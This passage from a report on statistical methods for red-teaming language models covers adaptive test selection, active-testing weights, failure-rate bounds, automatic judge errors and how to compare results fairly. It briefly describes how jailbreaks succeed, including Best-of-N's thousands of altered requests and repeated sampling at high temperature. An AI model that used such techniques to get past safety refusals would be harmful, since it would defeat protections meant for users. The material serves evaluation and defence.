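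On average, the greedy rule needed 43–44% fewer responses on the two agent benchmarks and more than 50% fewer on MT-Bench. It was also slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling. These savings measure how quickly each method approached the estimate it would have reached with all the stored responses. Measured against that estimate, cycling's error at ten responses per prompt was about three times the greedy rule's on both agent benchmarks. Measured against a plain count of prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, cycling's error was only 2% larger on ALFWorld and 11% larger on GAIA. The plain count is noisy because each prompt had only 20 stored responses, but the comparison still makes the savings less certain.

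On JailbreakBench, the greedy rule had almost no advantage. The target, GPT-4o-mini, refused nearly all the prompts nearly every time, so no prompt needed many more tests than another, and cycling through them was close to the best allocation. The high threshold added to the problem, because the researchers were counting prompts with a refusal rate above 0.95, which takes many tests to confirm. With their starting distribution, ten refusals in ten tries give only about a 70% chance that the true rate is above 0.95. It takes about 45 refusals in a row to raise that to 97%.

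When the threshold was 0.8 or lower, the greedy rule saved 54–84% of the responses on the same benchmark. Ten refusals in a row give 97% confidence that a prompt's refusal rate exceeds 0.8, so the rule could quickly move on to the few prompts still in doubt.

The 0.95 threshold would be a poor choice for a red team that wants to find failures. After 100 responses, the greedy rule had tried only 26 of the 100 prompts, because it kept retesting prompts that the model had already refused, to confirm that they were that safe. The stored responses imply a 90% chance that the model refused at least one harmful prompt less than 2% of the time. Cycling through the list would have tried any such prompt within the first 100 queries. A red team should therefore try every prompt on a short list at least once before using this rule.

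Repeats also help when a developer compares a model before and after a fix. If the greedy rule runs separately on each version, the two versions get different numbers of tests on each prompt, which can affect the comparison. Kher and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the largest combined value and sending it to both versions. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 queries per system, this joint rule identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling. Separate greedy searches identified it 92% of the time but almost never gave the two systems the same tests.

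## What can be concluded about a model from adaptively chosen tests?

Suppose an adaptive search tests 200 prompts from a pool of 10,000 and finds 40 failures. Testing the whole pool would have found 100. The failure rate is 20% among the tested prompts but 1% in the pool. For the same target model, a better selection criterion would have raised the 20% figure, and random selection would have lowered it to about 1%.

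If each prompt always gets the same result and the judge makes no mistakes, the 40 failures guarantee that the failure rate across the pool of 10,000 prompts is at least 0.4%. The 160 passes guarantee only that the rate is at most 98.4%, which is too high a limit to be useful. In a pool of a million prompts, the same 40 failures would guarantee a minimum of only 0.004%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. Adaptive search suits this purpose, but it isn't enough for a team that also wants a failure rate.

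### A separate random sample

The simplest remedy is to draw some prompts at random and calculate the failure rate from those alone. In 200 random tests of this pool, the team would expect two failures, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Two failures would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 3.6%. There is a 13% chance of finding none.

The team can use random tests it has already run as this sample, whether it ran them to start the search or to catch pockets of failures the search might miss. It should fix the number of random tests in advance and leave the adaptive results out of the calculation.

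The timing of the sample also matters. After the search has found 40 of the 100 failures, the 9,800 untested prompts contain the other 60, so a random sample of them would give an estimated failure rate of about 0.6%. To get the rate for the whole pool, the team has to multiply that rate by 9,800, add the 40 known failures and divide by 10,000.

This rate describes ordinary use only if the pool does.

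### Weighting tests by their chance of selection

Active testing estimates a rate from the selected tests themselves. The team chooses each test at random but gives some prompts a higher chance than others, then corrects for this by weighting the favoured prompts less. *Active Testing* (2021) used this correction to evaluate machine-learning models.

Suppose a surrogate marks 500 of the 10,000 prompts as suspicious. They contain 80 of the 100 failures, and the other 9,500 prompts contain 20. The team draws half of its 200 tests from each group. It expects 16 failures from the suspicious group and 0.2 from the rest, a raw failure rate of about 8%. But each suspicious prompt was ten times as likely to be drawn as in a plain random sample, so each of its results gets a weight of 0.1. Results from the other group get a weight of 1.9. The estimate is then

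$$\frac{16\times0.1+0.21\times1.9}{200}=0.01.$$

This example allows the team to draw the same prompt twice. If it never repeats a prompt, the weight of the $m$-th test out of $M$ is

$$v_m = (1-c_m)+c_m\,\frac{u_m}{q_m},\qquad c_m=\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $q_m$ is the team's probability of choosing that prompt, and $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability of choosing it purely at random. When the choice is purely random, $q_m=u_m$ and every weight is 1.

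In the example, the standard error falls from 0.70 to 0.47 percentage points. But about 81% of the time, the team finds no failure in the larger group. The estimate is then around 0.8%, and the standard error calculated from the results is only 0.19 points, even though one failure in that group would add almost a full percentage point to the estimate. The method's estimates are correct on average, but with a small budget they can look much more precise than they are.

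The correction requires every untested prompt to keep some chance of being selected. Expected improvement breaks this requirement because it always picks the top-ranked prompt, and no later calculation can fix this. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) meets the requirement by mixing in a small share of purely random choices.

Adding random choices to expected improvement makes the estimate valid but not efficient. Suppose the team picks at random for one test in ten and by expected improvement otherwise. The top-ranked prompts get weights close to zero because their selection was almost certain. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the 20 or so random tests, and a single failure among them raises it by about five percentage points. To benefit from the surrogate, the team has to spread its choices over many suspicious prompts. For pass/fail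 results, the rule that Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use for ordinary active testing selects each prompt with probability proportional to the square root of its predicted failure probability. In the example above, this rule would allocate about 31% of the tests to the suspicious group and lower the standard error slightly further, to 0.44 points.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied active testing to text classification, including movie reviews and hate speech. It estimated the average loss of Llama 2 models, where loss is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct label. The surrogate was another language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it stayed fixed during testing. Across four datasets, four versions of the target and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median estimation error was 32% lower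 than with random sampling.

Active testing did badly in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the evaluation of a 70-billion-parameter target on movie reviews. A weaker surrogate had worked well on the same data. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 examples with the highest loss and found that 75% had incorrect labels. Removing the high-loss examples fixed the problem.

A poor surrogate can also make weighting worse than random sampling, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found on two image datasets. The estimate is still unbiased, but the weights add more noise than the selection removes.

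### Letting a surrogate fill in the rest

A team can also estimate the rate by adding the failures it found to those its surrogate predicts among the untested prompts. If the 200 tests contain 40 failures and the surrogate predicts another 70, the estimate is 110 out of 10,000, or 1.1%. ProEval's performance estimates similarly rely on predictions for untested questions. This approach makes good use of few tests, but any error in the surrogate's predictions directly affects the estimate. If the surrogate has missed a cluster of 100 failing prompts, the true rate is 2.1%, and the team can't detect the error from the calculation.

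Importance sampling uses the surrogate only to decide which inputs to test. The team fits a probability distribution $q(x)$ to the predicted failures, draws new tests from it, and weights each result by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that the input occurs in use. The resulting estimate of the failure rate is unbiased if $q$ gives some probability to every input that can fail. With few tests, though, the estimate depends heavily on how well $q$ fits.

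Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, compare these approaches with one of their own. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a very large sample of inputs from $p(x)$, without testing them.
2. Choose tests that locate the failure boundary, and after every ten, recount the predicted failures in the large sample.
3. Stop when two successive changes in the estimate are smaller than the sampling error expected from a sample of that size.
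4. Spend the rest of the budget on the sampled inputs whose labels are least certain.
5. Count the observed result for each sampled input tested in the fourth step and the surrogate's prediction for all the others.

They tried this on four artificial functions, 30 times each. The last column shows how many failures random sampling would be expected to find with the same budget:

| Function | Inputs | Tests | True failure probability | Failures expected at random |
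|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie | 2 | 150 | 0.000075 | 0.01 |
| Ishigami | 3 | 300 | 0.00019 | 0.06 |
| Hartmann | 6 | 600 | 0.00001 | 0.006 |
| Plateau | 4 | 200 | 0.00043 | 0.09 |

Importance sampling was about right on average but varied the most from run to run. The two-stage method did better than spending the whole budget on the boundary in every case except Herbie, where the two performed about equally well.

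Booth and Renganathan also ran the method twice on the wing simulation from the earlier boundary-mapping study, with 500 tests each time. The first stage stopped after 180 tests in one run and 160 in the other. The estimated failure probabilities were 0.000337 and 0.000343, which is close agreement given that 500 random tests would have found no failures about 84% of the time. But the true probability is unknown, and both runs used the same kind of surrogate, so they could share an error.

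The method assumes that the system always gives the same output for the same input, so one test is enough to determine an input's label. This assumption doesn't hold for language models, and Booth and Renganathan say that noisy systems would need a new strategy with repeated tests. The method also requires a known $p(x)$, which a red team may not have. When Booth and Renganathan tried training the surrogate only on inputs drawn from $p(x)$, the starting data were overwhelmingly non-failures, and the later tests couldn't make up for that.

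### What zero failures permit

If 200 random tests find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/200}=0.0149,$$

or about 1.5%. At any higher rate, the chance of 200 passes in a row would be less than 5%. (A 95% interval that leaves 2.5% on each side has an upper end of 1.8%, so a report should say which kind of bound it uses.)

When responses vary, the bound applies to the chance that a randomly drawn prompt produces a failure on one try. A few prompts could still fail every time, and a million queries could still produce up to 15,000 failures. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would need 2,995 random tests without a failure. Those tests would cost about a dollar at the average price of the short exchanges mentioned earlier, or about 123,000 dollars at 41 dollars a test.

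The formula doesn't apply to adaptively chosen tests. If a search starts in a safe part of the pool and stays there, the model could pass 200 tests in a row even if it would fail 10% of the tests in the pool.

A search that is good at finding failures can provide stronger evidence than random sampling when it finds none, if the team knows how good the search is on similar models. Suppose the team had run the same search on many comparable models with failure rates of at least 1% and had found a failure at least 95% of the time. Finding none in the new model would then be good evidence that its failure rate is below 1%. A high success rate on a weaker model is not enough, because a stronger model may fail on different inputs.

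### Several categories at once

If a team reports a separate 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each of 12 harm categories, and the errors are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one bound is too low. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the categories, so each gets 0.05/12. For a category with no failures in 200 random tests, this raises the bound from 1.5% to 2.7%. Keeping every bound at 1.5% would take 363 tests per category instead of 199, also with no failures.

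If the same 200 responses contain no failures in any category, no correction is needed, because the 1.5% bound applies to the rate of failures of any kind and no single category can have a higher rate than that. This shortcut stops being useful once one category has failures. With five failures in A and none elsewhere, the bound on the overall rate is 5.2%, while the Bonferroni bound for each of the other 11 categories is still 2.7%. The team should choose its rule before it sees the results.

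Separate pools make the problem much worse because each category gets only its own tests. If a category's 16 tests find no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 17%, or 29% after correcting for 12 categories.

### Guaranteed bounds for a single prompt

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. Like Kapoor and colleagues, they search a tree of possible responses and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The sum omits any harmful responses the search hasn't found, so the bound holds no matter how the search chose its branches.

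To find harmful branches quickly, the method compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless example responses, then follows branches that are probable and close to the harmful examples. When a partial response is already harmful, the method adds that branch's whole probability to its total for harmful responses and stops exploring it. This assumes that nothing later in the response can make it harmless.

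For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful response was about 0.0000004. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was zero and its 95% confidence upper bound was 0.052. The true probability could therefore be anywhere between 0.0000004 and 0.052, a range of about five orders of magnitude. In other experiments the lower bound was as small as $10^{-34}$, which is enough to prove that harm is possible but too small to have practical significance.

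A safety claim needs a low upper bound on the probability of harm, and the method is no better than ordinary sampling at establishing one. An upper bound of one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless responses to that one prompt. The lower bound also depends on the definition of harm. Several experiments identified harm by a list of three words or phrases, so a warning that mentioned one would count as harmful.

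Each experiment covered several temperatures and other settings and took about an hour on an H100 graphics card. The method needs the model's token probabilities and internal activations, so an outside team couldn't use it on a closed model. Nazeri and colleagues leave bounds over a whole set of prompts to future work.

The bound concerns a single prompt, so a team can apply it to a prompt that an adaptive search chose. If the team instead estimates the probability by sampling, it should collect new responses and exclude the one that led it to choose the prompt.

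### How selection magnifies judge errors

Suppose a team sends 10,000 prompts and 50 produce real failures. If the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it flags 45 real failures and about 100 harmless responses. It classifies about 99% of all responses correctly, but about 69% of the responses it flags are false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relationship. If the true failure rate is $\alpha$, the expected judged rate is

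$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless responses it flags. In the example, the judged rate is 1.45%. Solving for $\alpha$ recovers the true 0.5%, but only if the team knows the judge's error rates very precisely. If it believed the false-positive rate was 1.3% instead of 1%, it would calculate a failure rate of 0.16%.

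Adaptive selection can reduce the share of false alarms or increase it. If a search finds an area where 20% of prompts cause real failures, 200 tests there at the same error rates produce 36 correct flags and fewer than two false ones. But if the judge wrongly flags half of all responses that contain fictional violence, the surrogate cannot distinguish those prompts from a real failure region, and the search may use most of its budget on them. In Lee and colleagues' check, people rejected about four in ten of the failures the classifier had reported.

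Repeated sampling causes a similar problem even without a surrogate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses to the same prompt.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models. The responses came from five attack methods, and an automatic judge had flagged all of them as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The printed percentages are the other way round, but the paper also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common.)

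One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. With the other attacks, human raters didn't consistently find the responses more harmful after further optimisation.

The researchers also tested four other judges on a balanced set of these responses, and their accuracy was close to chance. The judges may do better on ordinary responses, because this set contained only responses that one judge had already flagged and so left out the easy refusals. Still, the result suggests that a second judge is a poor check on the first. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

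The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, one flag has a 22% chance of being a real failure, and five flags have a 71% chance of including at least one. But a judge that misreads one response may misread the next four for the same reason, so it's safer to have people check the flagged responses.

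Checking only the flagged responses removes false alarms but doesn't find missed failures. In the example of 10,000 prompts, the team could check all 145 flagged responses by hand and confirm 45 failures. If it also checked a random 200 of the 9,855 unflagged responses, it would have a 90% chance of finding none of the five real failures there. If it found none, the 95% upper bound would be about 147 missed failures, so the team could conclude only that the failure rate was between 0.45% and 1.9%.

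Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' main method combines the two kinds of judgement more efficiently. It starts from easily obtained scores for the whole pool and uses a weighted sample of harder-to-obtain labels to estimate the correction. In tests on regression and image tasks with 500 labels, it usually gave lower errors than random sampling or ordinary active testing. For a red team, the automatic judge would provide the scores and people would provide the labels. The team would need the target model's response to every prompt in the pool, so the method would save rater time but not queries.

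### When two results are comparable

Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises differ in their purpose, setting and what they report, and *STAR* (2024) says the lack of agreed practice makes results hard to compare. Even "success rate" can refer to different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first figure counted the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second counted a single response. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

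When Llama 2 7B was sampled 50 times at a high temperature on each of 160 unaltered requests, at least one response was judged a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on the same model, although it used a different judge. Much of the success credited to sophisticated attacks could therefore have come from repeated sampling.

Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose two models each fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If it catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, the judged failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless responses, the judged rate is 60%.

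Adaptive testing gives each model different tests, which makes failure counts harder to compare. If a search finds 40 failures in one model and 30 in another, the second may be safer, or its search may have had an unlucky start. The usual standard error for a proportion doesn't settle this, because early results influence all the later tests. The team has to repeat the whole search with different random seeds to see how much the count varies.

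A reader needs at least these details to compare two results:

| Detail | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target model | Version, temperature and any standing instructions |
| Pool | Source, size and how many prompts cover each harm |
| Selection criterion | Formula, surrogate, starting tests and reference point |
| Budget | Queries, repeats per prompt and any earlier tests that supplied data |
| Thresholds | Score that counts as a failure, and whether one bad response is enough |
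| Judge | Version, instructions and error rates for each model and harm |
| Random seed | Seed for each search and the results of all repeated searches |

Matching these details lets the team compare two searches. To compare failure rates, the team also needs a random sample or recorded selection probabilities for each model. It should save every prompt, response and score, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that many comparison problems cannot be corrected afterwards without detailed records.

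Testing a second model on the prompts that made the first one fail biases the comparison against the first model, because the search chose those prompts for their failures. The same bias affects tests of a fix. Suppose a model fails half the time on each of 40 prompts, but failed on all 40 when the team tried each prompt once. If the team sends them again to the unchanged model, about 20 will pass, so a useless fix would appear to have halved the failures. The team should send the prompts again to both the original and the fixed model and compare only the new responses. It should also run a new search on the fixed model, since the fix may have caused failures on prompts that used to be safe.
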